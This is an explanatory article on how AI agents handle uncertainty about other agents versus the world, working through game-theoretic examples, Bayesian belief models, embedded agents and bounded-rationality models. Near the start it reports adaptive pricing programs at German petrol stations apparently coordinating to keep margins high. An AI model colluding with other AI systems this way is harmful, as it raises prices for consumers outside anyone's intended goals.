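# Uncertainty about other agents and uncertainty about the world in AI agents' decisions

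## The two kinds of uncertainty, shown in one example

An AI agent is a program that observes its surroundings and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Many agents act among programs or people with goals of their own, and can face two kinds of uncertainty. An agent faces *environmental uncertainty* when it doesn't know the state of the world, how the world changes, or what rewards it gives, apart from anyone's choices. It faces *strategic uncertainty* when it doesn't know what the other agents will do or what rule they use to choose.

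Petrol stations face both kinds of uncertainty. From 2017, many German stations let adaptive programs set their prices using past prices, the weather and information about competitors. A station is uncertain about both tomorrow's weather and a competitor's price, but its own price may well affect the competitor's price and does not affect the weather. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report on what can go wrong when AI systems interact, margins rose by 9% in non-monopoly markets after stations adopted the programs, and by 28% in markets with two sellers. The report presents these figures as a strong sign that the programs had adapted to keep prices high together.

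### Games, policies and beliefs

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) defines a game as consisting of the players, the actions open to each, and numbers, called *payoffs*, that express how much each player values each outcome. Every player's payoff depends on what all the players do.

A *policy* is a rule that gives an agent's action, or its action probabilities, in every situation the agent may meet. When two players meet once and choose at the same moment, there is only one situation, so a policy is just a single action or a set of action probabilities. Randomising can be useful. In matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, a player whose choice the opponent can predict will lose. Game theorists call a randomised policy a mixed strategy.

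An agent's *belief* is the set of probabilities it assigns to what it does not know. The *best response* to a belief about the other agents is the action with the highest expected payoff under that belief. An *equilibrium* is a set of policies, one per agent, in which each policy is a best response to the rest, so no agent gains by changing only its own policy.

### The same two gambles in two games

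In *Measuring strategic-uncertainty attitudes*, Bruttel, Bulutay and colleagues (2022) ran a laboratory experiment on two small games that show the difference. The players, here called Ann and Bob, each choose L or R without seeing the other's choice. The payoffs are in euros, with Ann's listed first.

| | Stag hunt, Bob plays L | Stag hunt, Bob plays R | Entry game, Bob plays L | Entry game, Bob plays R |
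|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann plays L | 20, 20 | 15, 5 | 5, 5 | 25, 20 |
| Ann plays R | 5, 15 | 25, 25 | 20, 25 | 15, 15 |

The stag hunt is named after hunters who can bring down a stag only by working together, and its players do best when they all make the same choice. Players do best by choosing differently in the entry game, which models firms deciding whether to enter a market with little room.

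In the stag hunt, R pays Ann 25 if Bob plays R and 5 if he plays L, while L pays her 15 if Bob plays R and 20 if he plays L. Her payoffs in the entry game form the same two gambles with the labels swapped, so L pays 25 or 5 and R pays 15 or 20. In both games, we can call the gamble that pays 25 or 5 the wide gamble and the one that pays 20 or 15 the narrow gamble.

Let q be Ann's probability that Bob plays R. The wide gamble is then worth 5 + 20q to her on average and the narrow one 20 − 5q. The two are equal when 25q = 15, that is at q = 0.6, where both are worth 17. Above 0.6 she should take the wide gamble and below it the narrow one, in both games. (This assumes that she cares only about the average. If she dislikes risk, she needs a somewhat higher q before the wide gamble is worth taking.)

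Suppose that a machine draws Bob's move and picks R with probability 0.7. The wide gamble is then worth 19 and the narrow one 16.5. Bob's payoffs are irrelevant, so the two games are the same problem for Ann, apart from the letters. If she does not know the machine's odds, she faces what economists call *ambiguity* (unknown probabilities) instead of *risk* (known probabilities), but the ambiguity is the same in both games.

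With a real Bob, the second number in each cell matters. In the stag hunt, R is the wide gamble for Bob too, so Ann collects her 25 when he is bold. In the entry game, R is the narrow gamble for him, so she collects it when he is cautious. If she thinks that people mostly play safe, she should take the narrow gamble in the stag hunt and the wide one in the entry game. Her payoffs and her opinion of people are the same in both games, but the right choices are opposite because the game is evidence about what Bob will do, whereas it was no evidence about what the machine would do.

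Her belief must also still make sense when she considers that Bob is reasoning about her. If each player in the stag hunt is fairly sure that the other will play R, both play R, which makes their beliefs true. If each player in the entry game is fairly sure that the other will play R, both play L, which makes their beliefs false. For the same reason, level-k reasoning, where each level best-responds to the level below, can settle on one action in the stag hunt but alternates between actions in the entry game.

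The equilibria follow from the table:

- In the stag hunt, both play L and get 20 each, or both play R and get 25 each.
- In the entry game, one plays L and gets 25 while the other plays R and gets 20. There are two such equilibria, one for each way of sharing out the parts.
- Each game also has a mixed equilibrium in which both players choose R with probability 0.6. A player is willing to randomise only when both actions are worth the same, and the other's 0.6 is what makes them so. The average payoff is 17 in both games.

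In the mixed equilibrium, the players choose differently 48% of the time, which is a failure in the stag hunt but a success in the entry game.

Each game has three equilibria, so Ann still can't be sure what Bob will do. Bruttel and colleagues point out that economic theory mostly uses equilibrium concepts that assume away this strategic uncertainty. The stag hunt shows why the uncertainty matters. Both players would prefer that they both choose R. But if Ann thinks Bob is equally likely to choose L or R, her expected payoff is 17.5 from L and only 15 from R, and Bob can make the same calculation about her.

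Environmental uncertainty enters the stag hunt if the stag may be missing. If two R's pay 25 with probability w and only 5 otherwise, Ann's break-even point becomes q = 3/(1 + 4w). At w = 0.8 she needs to be 71% sure of Bob rather than 60%, and once w falls to 0.5 she has no reason to prefer R even if she is certain of him. The two kinds of uncertainty are distinct here but not independent. If Bob also knows w, he is more reluctant to choose R for the same reason, so doubt about the stag should also lower Ann's q.

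### Where doubt about another agent's goals belongs

So far Ann has known Bob's payoffs, but an agent often doesn't know another's payoffs. *Structural uncertainty* means not knowing a feature of the game itself, such as another player's goals or private information. The economist Adam Brandenburger distinguished it from strategic uncertainty in 1996. Strategic uncertainty concerns the players' "purposeful behavior". Structural uncertainty, as he used the term according to Morris and Shin's *Measuring Strategic Uncertainty* (2002), concerns the underlying fundamentals.

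By this definition, doubt about Bob's goals is structural, even though it is doubt about Bob. If Ann sees only her own payoffs, she cannot tell the stag hunt from the entry game, because they differ in what Bob wants. Suppose, with invented figures, that she thinks the two games are equally likely and expects Bob to play R with probability 0.4 in the stag hunt and 0.8 in the entry game. Her overall q is then 0.6, and either gamble is worth 17 euros. If she learns which game it is, she takes the narrow gamble in the stag hunt, worth 18 euros, or the wide one in the entry game, worth 21. Learning Bob's goals is therefore worth 2.5 euros to her on average, but she is still unsure what he will do, since her probability that he plays R is either 0.4 or 0.8.

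Philosophers and game theorists have argued about how far one kind of uncertainty can be reduced to another. John Harsanyi, who founded the theory of games with private information, held that all uncertainty about a game's structure reduces to uncertainty about payoffs. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Stalnaker calls the acts of other agents "just facts about an uncertain world", like chance events, and holds that their utilities matter only as information that helps to predict those acts. The example supports Stalnaker on one point, because Bob's goals affected Ann's decision only through q. Once q is fixed, she chooses exactly as she would against the machine, although she gets q from different evidence in each case.

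Strategic uncertainty remains even when everything structural is known. Morris and Shin prove this for an example that the economist Lawrence Summers gave an audience in 2000. He asked them to imagine that each of them had lent him $10. Those who stay earn $1 if he remains solvent and lose the $10 if he does not. Those who withdraw break even. He remains solvent as long as no more than a third of them withdraw.

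Morris and Shin scale the payoffs so that success is worth 1 and staying costs c, here 10/11. They give each lender a slightly different cost, spread evenly within a distance ε of a common value, and assume that every common value is equally likely beforehand. Suppose that every lender whose cost is below some cut-off stays. For a lender exactly at the cut-off, its own cost is equally likely to hold any rank among the lenders' costs, so every share of stayers, from none to all, is equally likely too. This is true however small ε is, so even when the lenders know one another's costs almost perfectly, the lender at the cut-off still has no idea how many will stay.

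If success needs a share k of the lenders to stay, the chance of failure is k, so the cut-off, the cost at which staying breaks even, is 1 − k. In Summers's case, k is two thirds, so the cut-off is one third. The actual cost of 10/11 is far above that, so everyone withdraws, although they would all be better off if everyone stayed. Summers had guessed that this better outcome was the robust one.

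Other authors divide uncertainty differently, and the same term can mean different things in different papers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four sources of uncertainty in games, which may overlap: what the others will do, what they are thinking, how the game is built, and which moves they have already made. In *Risk-Sensitive Bayesian Games for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Policy Uncertainty*, Eriksson and Alibeigi (2022) distinguish uncertainty about the players' types, meaning their utility functions and available policies, from the randomness of transitions and actions. This puts another agent's goals and its range of policies in one category. In *Managing Uncertainty in LLM-based Multi-Agent System Operation* (2026), Zhang, Yue and He classify the uncertainties in a medical system built from several language models. They separate nature-driven randomness from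 agent-driven "interaction uncertainty", such as the mutual influence of a cardiologist and the AI. They use "structural uncertainty" in a different sense, for uncertainty about how the system picks and arranges its own components while it runs.

Barfuss and Mann (2022), in *Modeling the effects of environmental and perceptual uncertainty*, distinguish stochastic uncertainty (what will happen), state uncertainty (what currently is) and strategic uncertainty (what others are going to do). Environmental uncertainty covers the first two. Their mathematics keeps the three apart in a helpful way. The average reward of an action, given what the agent observes, is a sum over all possible states s, all actions of the others and all next states s′ of the product

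B(s) × Y(others' actions in s) × T(s′, given s and everyone's actions) × reward.

B is the probability of each state given the observation, Y comes from the other agents' policies, and T describes how the world changes. Each kind of uncertainty has its own factor, but they are not fully separate, because B depends on how often each state occurs, which depends on how all the agents act.

The same formula explains how the machine could replace Bob. If the other agents' policies never change, we can sum over their actions once and make Y part of T. *Opponent Modeling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states that, for a learning agent with stationary opponents, the problem reduces to a single-agent problem and the opponents can be treated as part of the world. The reduction fails if the opponents learn or adapt, because their policies then change over time.

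### Chance and ignorance

Uncertainty about other agents and uncertainty about the world can each be *aleatoric*, meaning it comes from chance, or *epistemic*, meaning it comes from ignorance. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) illustrates both with an agent that must play an unfamiliar arcade game. The agent's uncertainty about how the game works is epistemic. If the game is Tetris, uncertainty about the next piece is aleatoric, because its shape is random even to an agent that knows the rules perfectly. *Ensemble-MIX* (Danino and Shimkin, 2025) extends the distinction to settings with several learning agents, where uncertainty from other agents' randomised choices is aleatoric and uncertainty from an incomplete grasp of their policies is epistemic.

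| | The world | Other agents |
|---|---|---|
| Chance (aleatoric) | The next piece in Tetris; noise in a sensor | Bob rolls a die and plays R six times in ten |
| Ignorance (epistemic) | How an unfamiliar game changes state and what it rewards | Whether Bob's probability of R is 0.4 or 0.8 |

Strategic uncertainty fills the whole right-hand column, so it would be a mistake to equate it with ignorance, or environmental uncertainty with chance.

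The two rows are harder to tell apart for other agents than for the world. The 0.6 in the mixed equilibrium is an example. If Bob rolls a die, years of studying him won't help Ann predict his next move. If he has already decided and she doesn't know what he chose, the 0.6 describes her ignorance, and a look at his notes would end it. Her best response is the same in both cases, but she gains from seeing his notes only in the second. Game theorists disagree over whether a mixed strategy represents real randomising or the opponents' uncertainty about a player's choice.

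Partners that learn raise a similar difficulty. Danino and Shimkin count shifts in the other agents' policies as aleatoric. These shifts look like noise to an agent that models its partner as fixed, but an agent that models how its partner learns could predict some of them. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, argues that whether a source of uncertainty counts as reducible depends on the definitions and on the class of models allowed. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers, notes that measuring more features can reduce uncertainty that had looked irreducible.

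Many machine-learning papers define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data removes. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) disputes this, arguing that some ignorance remains however much data a system gets from the setting it runs in, though a single sample from elsewhere can remove it. Other agents seem especially likely to cause this kind of ignorance. If Ann has watched Bob play L in a thousand stag hunts, she can predict the next one well, but she may have learned little about whether he would play R in the entry game. She would need to see him play the entry game to learn that.

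## Deciding whether to model another agent separately from the world

Once Ann has a probability q that Bob will play R, she chooses as she would against a machine with the same odds. This suggests a simple design in which an AI agent keeps one set of probabilities for everything unknown, including Bob's move and the weather, and takes the action with the highest expected payoff. Whether this design works depends on where q comes from and whether q stays the same when Ann changes what she does.

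### The case for one undivided belief

Kadane and Larkey (1982), in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, defended this design for human players. They started from the Bayesian view that a rational person can assign a subjective probability to any event, including another person's choice. *Assessing Strategic Risk* (Aumann and Dreze, 2005) summarises their proposal: each player forms a probability distribution over the others' strategies however she likes, then chooses the strategy that maximises her expected utility under it. The theory no longer uses equilibrium or analyses what the players believe about one another's beliefs. Kadane and Larkey recommended drawing on cognitive psychology to help assign the probabilities.

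Harsanyi (1982), in a comment on *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, replied that this ignores the information that the players are rational and expect each other to be rational. Suppose that one of Bob's two actions gives him a lower payoff than the other whatever Ann does. Ann can assign that action a probability of 0.9 without violating the laws of probability, but if she knows Bob's payoffs and that he maximises them, 0.9 is a bad estimate. Harsanyi added that even when players are not fully rational, the theory of rational play can help them form reasonable expectations.

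His reply limits what Ann may believe, but it does not require her to hold two separate beliefs. Kadane and Larkey could accept Bob's rationality as more evidence to weigh against his record. The harder problem is that Bob's rationality includes his reasoning about Ann.

### Beliefs about beliefs

In the stag hunt, how likely Ann thinks Bob is to hunt stag depends on what she thinks he expects of her. His expectation depends on what he thinks she expects of him, and so on without end. In papers published in 1967 and 1968, Harsanyi avoided writing out this endless series of expectations by giving each player a set of possible *types*. A type consists of the player's payoffs and the probabilities the player assigns to the other players' types. Hammond, in *Consequentialism and Bayesian Rationality in Normal Form Games*, adds a rule for choosing between equally good actions, which makes a type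 a hypothesis about another agent that is specific enough to predict its actions.

In an invented example, Ann and Bob can each be hopeful or wary. A hopeful player assigns probability 0.8 to the other being hopeful, and a wary player assigns it 0.3. Hopeful players play R and wary players play L. Both choices are best responses, because 0.8 is above the break-even point of 0.6 and 0.3 is below it.

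These few numbers determine every level of belief. A hopeful Ann gives Bob's R a probability of 0.8. On average, she expects him to give her own R a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.7. One level up, her estimate of his estimate of the probability she gives to his R is 0.65. The levels continue forever, but they don't have to be written out. Di Tillio (2006) proved in *Subjective Expected Utility in Games* that explicit hierarchies and types are equivalent even in a more general setting that starts from preferences instead of probabilities.

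Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, used a similar construction to reconcile the two camps. He made each player's choice part of the state of the world, like the weather. He also assumed a *common prior*, meaning that the players' probabilities differ only because their information differs. He proved that if all the players maximise expected utility, all know this, all know that the others know it, and so on, then the joint probability distribution over their actions is a *correlated equilibrium*, meaning that no player who knows only her own action would expect to gain by switching.

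For example, suppose Ann and Bob are both hopeful with probability 0.48 and both wary with probability 0.28, and each of the two mixed cases has probability 0.12. A hopeful Ann then assigns probability 0.48/0.60 = 0.8 to Bob's R, and a wary Ann assigns it 0.12/0.40 = 0.3, as before.

Aumann therefore derived an equilibrium from the same Bayesian premise that had led Kadane and Larkey to abandon equilibrium. But his result depends heavily on the players having a common prior. Aumann shows that without it, both players in a zero-sum game can expect to win 3.

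It is also unclear how an agent should find its prior. Larrouy and Lecouteux (2017), in *Mindreading and Endogenous Beliefs in Games*, object that theorists work priors out backwards from the equilibrium, so they don't help a player decide what to do. The 0.8 and 0.3 above have this defect. Larrouy and Lecouteux propose that Ann instead imagine herself in Bob's position, work out what she would do, and predict that he will do the same. This can fail if Bob reasons differently. For instance, if he always picks the action with the best worst case, he plays L in the stag hunt whatever he believes about Ann.

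### Betting on the weather and betting on Bob

Mariotti (1995), in *Is Bayesian Rationality Compatible with Strategic Rationality?*, argued that the conflict is more fundamental than the choice of a prior. He showed that two of the less controversial axioms behind subjective probability are inconsistent with elementary principles of game theory, and he called for a "divorce" between game theory and the theory of individual decisions.

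The difficulty arises because decision theorists define subjective probabilities by betting odds. The odds at which Ann would bet on rain give her probability of rain, and offering her the bet does not affect whether it rains. But offering her a bet on Bob's move gives her a new stake in the game. If Bob knows about the bet, he may expect her to play differently and change his own move in response.

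Aumann and Dreze give an example in which two players get 7 each if they coordinate on one pair of actions, 1 each if they coordinate on another, and nothing if they fail to coordinate. The first outcome is the obvious one to aim for. To measure the players' beliefs, each is then offered a side bet that pays 8 if the other chooses the action from the second pair. With the bets, the second outcome pays 9 each while the first still pays 7, so the game becomes a stag hunt and the players have reason to change the beliefs the bets were meant to measure.

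Hammond describes Pierpaolo Battigalli's solution, in which an exact clone of Ann does the betting, with stakes that affect nobody else. Aumann and Dreze's own solution is to have Ann rank only the strategies the game really gives her and lotteries over its outcomes. They prove that if her rankings are consistent, she acts as if she had a probability for each of Bob's strategies and maximised her expected payoff. They conclude that consistent choice obeys "the same basic logic in games against nature and in games of strategy".

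Both repairs preserve the expected-payoff calculation, so the separation Mariotti proposes seems unnecessary for that purpose. But Bob still differs from the weather, because Ann's probability of rain holds whatever options she has, while her probability for Bob's move applies only to one particular game.

### A test for folding another agent into the world

Ann can model Bob as part of the world if his policy doesn't depend on hers. To test this, she should ask whether his action probabilities in a given situation would stay the same if she followed a different policy.

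The prisoner's dilemma shows what is at stake. In the version that Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, use, two players who cooperate get 3 each and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator 0. Let Ann play many rounds against one of two partners. The coin-flipper cooperates with probability 0.5 in every round. The copier cooperates in the opening round and afterwards repeats Ann's previous move, a policy known as tit for tat. Ann's long-run average payoffs per round are:

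| Ann's policy | Against the coin-flipper | Against the copier |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1.5 | 3 |
| Always defect | 2.5 | 1 |
| Choose at random, half and half | 2 | 2 |

Suppose Ann first plays a thousand rounds at random to gather data. The coin-flipper and the copier each cooperate about half the time, and with either of them she averages 2.5 when she defects and 1.5 when she cooperates. If she treats her partner as noise, she concludes that she should always defect. That is right against the coin-flipper, but against the copier her average drops to 1 when she could have had 3. She could have avoided the mistake by comparing each of her partner's moves with her own move in the round before.

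But the copier's rule is fixed. If Ann counts her own last move as part of the state of the world, she can predict his next move and plan against him in the ordinary way. If she defects once and then goes back to cooperating, she gains 1 now and loses 3 in the next round, so she should cooperate as long as she values the next round at more than a third of the present one. Although his moves depend on hers, his policy does not depend on her policy, so she can still include him in her model of the world.

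Folding him in becomes harder, or fails, in the following cases:

- **Bob learns.** If he adjusts his rule to Ann's play over hundreds of rounds, his behaviour depends on everything he has learned. She could still treat his way of learning as a fixed rule, but the state of the world would have to include his memory, which she usually can't see and may not be able to infer.
- **Bob anticipates Ann.** Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a program that reads its opponent's code. It cooperates outright with probability 1%, and otherwise simulates the opponent and copies the result. In a single round against it, a program that always cooperates earns 3, and one that always defects earns 0.01 × 4 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.03. There are no past moves to record, so Ann's model of the world would need her own program as an input.
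- **Bob changes after Ann changes her policy.** Suppose that she correctly identifies the coin-flipper and starts to defect in every round. He now earns only 0.5 per round. His owner notices, replaces him with a program that always defects and doubles that to 1, and Ann's own average falls from 2.5 to 1. Her data were accurate until she acted on them.

Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, call such exploitation *self-undermining*. They write the transition probabilities as P<sub>π</sub>(s′ | s, a) instead of P(s′ | s, a) because the probabilities depend on the agent's own policy π. An estimate made under an old policy may therefore be wrong under a new one. The petrol stations have this problem because a competitor's program can respond to a new pricing policy in ways that don't appear in past prices.

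### Playing against a copy

Software is easy to copy, so an AI agent may well meet another instance of itself. Suppose two agents, Ann and Bob, run the same program and play the prisoner's dilemma once, without communicating. Ann's choice has no effect on Bob's, but the program makes them both choose the same action.

Suppose Ann believes Bob will cooperate with probability p, whatever she chooses. Cooperating is then worth 3p to her and defecting is worth 4p + (1 − p) = 1 + 3p, so defecting is better by exactly 1 for any p. But this belief is inaccurate if Bob is a copy of Ann. He will certainly make the same choice she does, so p should be 1 if she cooperates and 0 if she defects.

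Now let r be the probability that Bob does the same as Ann, whichever action she takes. Cooperating is worth 3r to Ann, and defecting is worth r + 4(1 − r) = 4 − 3r. Cooperating is better if r is above two thirds. If Bob is an exact copy of Ann, cooperating earns her 3 instead of 1.

Philosophers still disagree about whether Ann should use r in this way. *Evidential decision theory* recommends the action that is the best evidence of a good outcome, which here is cooperation. *Causal decision theory* bases its recommendation only on the effects of her action. A causal theorist can agree that the two choices will match and still say that Ann should defect, because her choice does not cause Bob's and defecting gives her 1 more whatever he does. Conitzer and Oesterheld trace the dispute to a 1969 paper by Robert Nozick. The dispute matters less to a developer who writes the program for both players,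 because the developer's choice causes both actions.

Aumann allows the players' actions to be correlated, but he sides with the causal theorists. In his view, a player's evidence about the others is the information that led to her choice, not the choice itself. So when he checks whether Ann would gain by switching, he holds her belief about Bob fixed, and in the prisoner's dilemma she always gains by defecting. If Bob is a copy of Ann, it is hard to see what justifies holding that belief fixed, because any reasoning that led Ann to switch would lead Bob to switch too.

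Two copies of a language model can share a policy and still make different choices, because language models usually sample their answers at random. If both cooperate with probability p and draw independently, each earns 1 + 2p on average, so their best shared policy is to cooperate every time. But if Ann already knows p, she learns nothing new about Bob's draw from her own. How often copies of real language models make the same choice is an empirical question.

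### Agents that predict their own actions

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) build this kind of evidence into the agent's beliefs. A standard Bayesian agent considers hypotheses about its environment, which may contain other agents but not the agent itself. Their *embedded* agent considers hypotheses about whole universes that include its own behaviour, and predicts its own actions as well as its observations. It can therefore learn that its actions and Bob's tend to match.

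Suppose Ann assigns probability s to Bob being her copy and 1 − s to him choosing by coin flip, and her own choice doesn't change s. Her expected payoff is 3s + 1.5(1 − s) if she cooperates and s + 2.5(1 − s) if she defects, so cooperating is better when s is above one third. An agent whose belief about Bob's choice didn't depend on its own choice would defect at every value of s.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that embedded agents who play one another eventually come close to a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent's policy is a best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its behaviour is correlated with that of others. This can allow cooperation that ordinary equilibrium rules out, such as cooperation between copies of the same agent in the prisoner's dilemma.

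The proof requires each agent's prior to give the truth positive probability, a condition called a *grain of truth*. This condition is hard to meet when the agents model each other. Suppose Ann lists the policies Bob might have and computes her best response, and Bob's list of her possible policies doesn't include it. He can add it, but his own best response may then change to one that is missing from her list. This is the same regress as the regress of beliefs, applied to whole policies. Meulemans and colleagues address it by proving that there is a predictor that can reason consistently about universes containing agents that use the same predictor.

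They also start their ideal agent with a prior that favours simple universes. A universe in which two agents share a program takes less information to describe than one in which they have unrelated programs, so the agent expects some similarity before it has observed anyone. This expectation may be risky in a competitive setting, where a rival can profit from looking similar. If Ann cooperates because she thinks Bob is probably a copy of her, but he is a program that always defects, she gets 0.

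These agents are theoretical ideals, since no computer can calculate a prior over all computable universes exactly. Meulemans and colleagues link them to current systems because the large pretrained models behind AI agents also predict actions and observations together. But they say developers usually treat that predictive model only as a starting point for reinforcement learning, which improves the policy on past data without using the model to look ahead.

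### Two positions from 2026

Meulemans and colleagues treat even more as part of the world than Kadane and Larkey did, since they include the agent itself. Trivedi and colleagues, by contrast, consider treating other agents as part of the environment a basic error of AI design. Developers train models on fixed data, adjust them against frozen reward models and score them on fixed benchmarks. None of these respond to the model, but people, institutions and other programs do once it is released.

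Trivedi and colleagues argue that even a capable system could not simply predict those responses, because a large deployment creates situations without precedent, people change their behaviour when they expect a system to predict it, and the possible combinations of agents soon become too many to model. They add that even perfect predictions would not make it legitimate for a system to settle outcomes for people who had no say. This last argument is political and has no bearing on how Ann should represent Bob.

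Trivedi and colleagues' other arguments are strong where a system enters a society once and at scale. The convergence results of Meulemans and colleagues are of little help there, because they require long interaction and a prior that already contains the truth. But Ann's mistake with the coin-flipper was to assume that his policy would stay the same when hers changed. She could have made the same mistake with a separate model of Bob, or avoided it with a single model that allowed for his response. Trivedi and colleagues also expect the methods they criticise to remain effective in narrow domains.

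In their work on the medical system, Zhang and colleagues argue instead that interaction uncertainty cannot be broken down into the behaviours of independent agents, because each agent keeps adapting to the others. They call this "strategic irreducibility" and place it among the uncertainties that remain even with complete information.

The copier supports the first part of this claim. He always cooperates with a partner who always cooperates, almost never with one who always defects, and half the time with the coin-flipper, so how uncertain his next move is depends on his partner. Two copiers cooperate indefinitely, but if one defects once by mistake, they take turns defecting from then on and average 2 each instead of 3. The uncertainty can't be divided between the agents, but knowing both policies would remove it, apart from any random draws.

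Nobody has that information when a cardiologist works with an AI system, so the second part of the claim may do little harm in practice. Zhang and colleagues' proposed remedy also makes sense without that part. When agents' actions conflict or their feedback loops become unstable, the controlling software changes how the agents interact, not how each one reasons. For example, it can add an arbiter or limit how many agents can act at once.

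## Choosing hypotheses about what others will do

Whether Ann models Bob separately or as part of the world, she needs a probability q that he plays R. Before she has seen him play, she can get q only from an assumption about how he chooses. A weak assumption is unlikely to be wrong but may leave q anywhere between 0 and 1, while a strong one gives a definite number that may be badly off.

### What rationality alone implies

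Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, and Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, independently worked out what Ann can conclude if she knows only that both players are rational, that each knows this of the other, and so on without end. In Bernheim's version, each player assigns probabilities to the other's choice and picks a best response. An action is *rationalizable* if a player can justify it with an endless chain of beliefs about beliefs in which every action anyone expects is a best response to some belief about the other player's choice.

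In some games, the assumption leaves only one possible choice. Suppose many players each name a number from 0 to 100, and the one closest to two thirds of the average wins a prize. The target can't exceed about 66.7, so nobody has a reason to name a higher number. But if nobody does, the target can't exceed about 44.4. Repeating this reasoning rules out every number except 0.

Rationalizability excludes no actions in the stag hunt or the entry game. In the stag hunt, Ann can defend R by saying that Bob will play R because he expects R from her, and she can defend L in the same way. In the entry game, she can defend L by saying that Bob will play R because he expects L from her, and she can defend R by saying that he will play L because he expects R from her. *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking*, a survey of how people reason in games, notes that rationalizability leaves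 behaviour completely unrestricted in many games.

Rationalizability does settle the stag hunt when w, the probability that the stag is there, is below 0.5. Two R's will then probably yield only 5, and L is better whatever Bob does. If both players know w, each can infer from it that the other won't play R, so q is 0.

### Adding correct beliefs

Equilibrium adds the assumption that the players' beliefs about each other are correct. This narrows q to 0, 0.6 or 1 in both games, but Ann cannot determine from this assumption which of the three to use.

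Bernheim argued that rationality does not require equilibrium play. The players choose once, without seeing each other's choices, so they have no chance to correct a mistaken belief. If Ann and Bob both play L in the entry game, each confident that the other will play R, they get 5 each, but neither has reasoned badly.

They may still reach an equilibrium if something outside the game aligns their expectations, such as an agreement or a shared custom. Bernheim adapts an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which two people must meet in New York without arranging a place. Two natives would go to Grand Central Station, and two tourists would go to the Empire State Building. But when a native has to meet a tourist and each knows the other's habit, no place is obvious. AI agents from different developers could be in the same position, each with a sensible convention that the other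 does not share.

### Adding mistakes

People sometimes choose the worse of two actions, and they do so more often when the difference is small. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, built this into equilibrium. In a *quantal response equilibrium*, better actions are likelier but no action is certain, and each player correctly anticipates the others' error-prone behaviour. Most applications use the logit formula, in which the probability of action a is

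P(a) = exp(λu(a)) / Σ<sub>b</sub> exp(λu(b)).

Here u(a) is the expected payoff of action a, given how the others really behave, the sum runs over all the player's actions, and λ measures how sensitive choices are to payoffs. At λ = 0 the player chooses at random. At λ = 0.1 per euro, an action worth 10 euros more than another is about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen.

In the stag hunt, R is worth 25q − 15 more than L, so if both players behave alike, q must satisfy q = 1/(1 + exp(−λ(25q − 15))). In the entry game the difference has the opposite sign. Starting from random play and raising λ gives these probabilities of R:

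| λ | Stag hunt | Entry game |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.56 |
| 1 | almost 0 | 0.59 |

In the stag hunt, a few errors make R less attractive, so players choose it less often, which makes it less attractive still. In the entry game, entering becomes more attractive as it becomes rarer, which holds q just below 0.6. When λ is above about 0.28, the stag hunt has further solutions, including one near q = 1, but the path that starts from random play ends at L. McKelvey and Palfrey proved that in almost all games, following this path in the logit version leads to a unique equilibrium as the errors vanish.

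Researchers usually choose λ to fit the data, and the fit is often very good. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, proved that a good fit may mean little. Quantal response models add a random error to each action's payoff, and the logit version draws these errors independently from one particular distribution. If modellers can choose a different distribution for each action, they can reproduce any behaviour in any single game, provided every action has some chance of being chosen. This holds even if the errors must be independent and average zero.

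The logit version does exclude some behaviour, but how much depends on the game. If the players behave alike and share one λ, it allows every frequency of R in the stag hunt except those between 0.5 and 0.6, while in the entry game it allows only frequencies between 0.5 and 0.6. A researcher who finds that 30% of players choose R would therefore learn almost nothing about the theory in the stag hunt, but would refute it in the entry game. Haile and colleagues recommend testing how behaviour changes between related games, while holding the errors fixed or restricting how they may vary.

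### Counting steps of reasoning

Quantal response relaxes the assumption that players always choose a best response but keeps the assumption that their beliefs are correct. Level-k reasoning does the opposite. A level-0 player chooses without thinking about anyone else, and each higher level best-responds to the level just below. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, write this as

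a<sup>(k)</sup> = BR(a<sup>(k−1)</sup>),

where a<sup>(k)</sup> is the action of level k and BR means best response.

Suppose level 0 picks L or R with equal probability. A level-1 player then has q = 0.5, which is below the break-even point of 0.6, so it plays L in the stag hunt and R in the entry game. In the stag hunt, every higher level also plays L, because L is the best response to L. In the entry game, level 2 expects R and plays L, level 3 expects L and plays R, and higher levels continue to alternate.

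Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, thought it implausible that a player who reasons five steps would expect everyone else to reason exactly four. In their *cognitive hierarchy*, a level-k player expects a mixture of all the lower levels in their true proportions, while overlooking anyone who reasons as far or further. They assume that the share of players at level k follows a Poisson distribution,

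f(k) = e<sup>−τ</sup>τ<sup>k</sup>/k!,

where τ is the average number of steps. A level-k player then assigns to each lower level h the probability

g<sub>k</sub>(h) = f(h) / (f(0) + … + f(k−1)).

With τ = 1.5, for example, level 1 is 1.5 times as common as level 0. A level-2 player thus assigns 0.4 to level 0 and 0.6 to level 1. In the entry game level 0 plays R half the time and level 1 always does, so q is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.8, and level 2 plays L. The next levels follow in the same way:

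| Level | Share of players | Probability it gives to R | What it plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | – | L or R at random |
| 1 | 33% | 0.50 | R |
| 2 | 25% | 0.80 | L |
| 3 | 13% | 0.55 | R |
| 4 | 5% | 0.61 | L |
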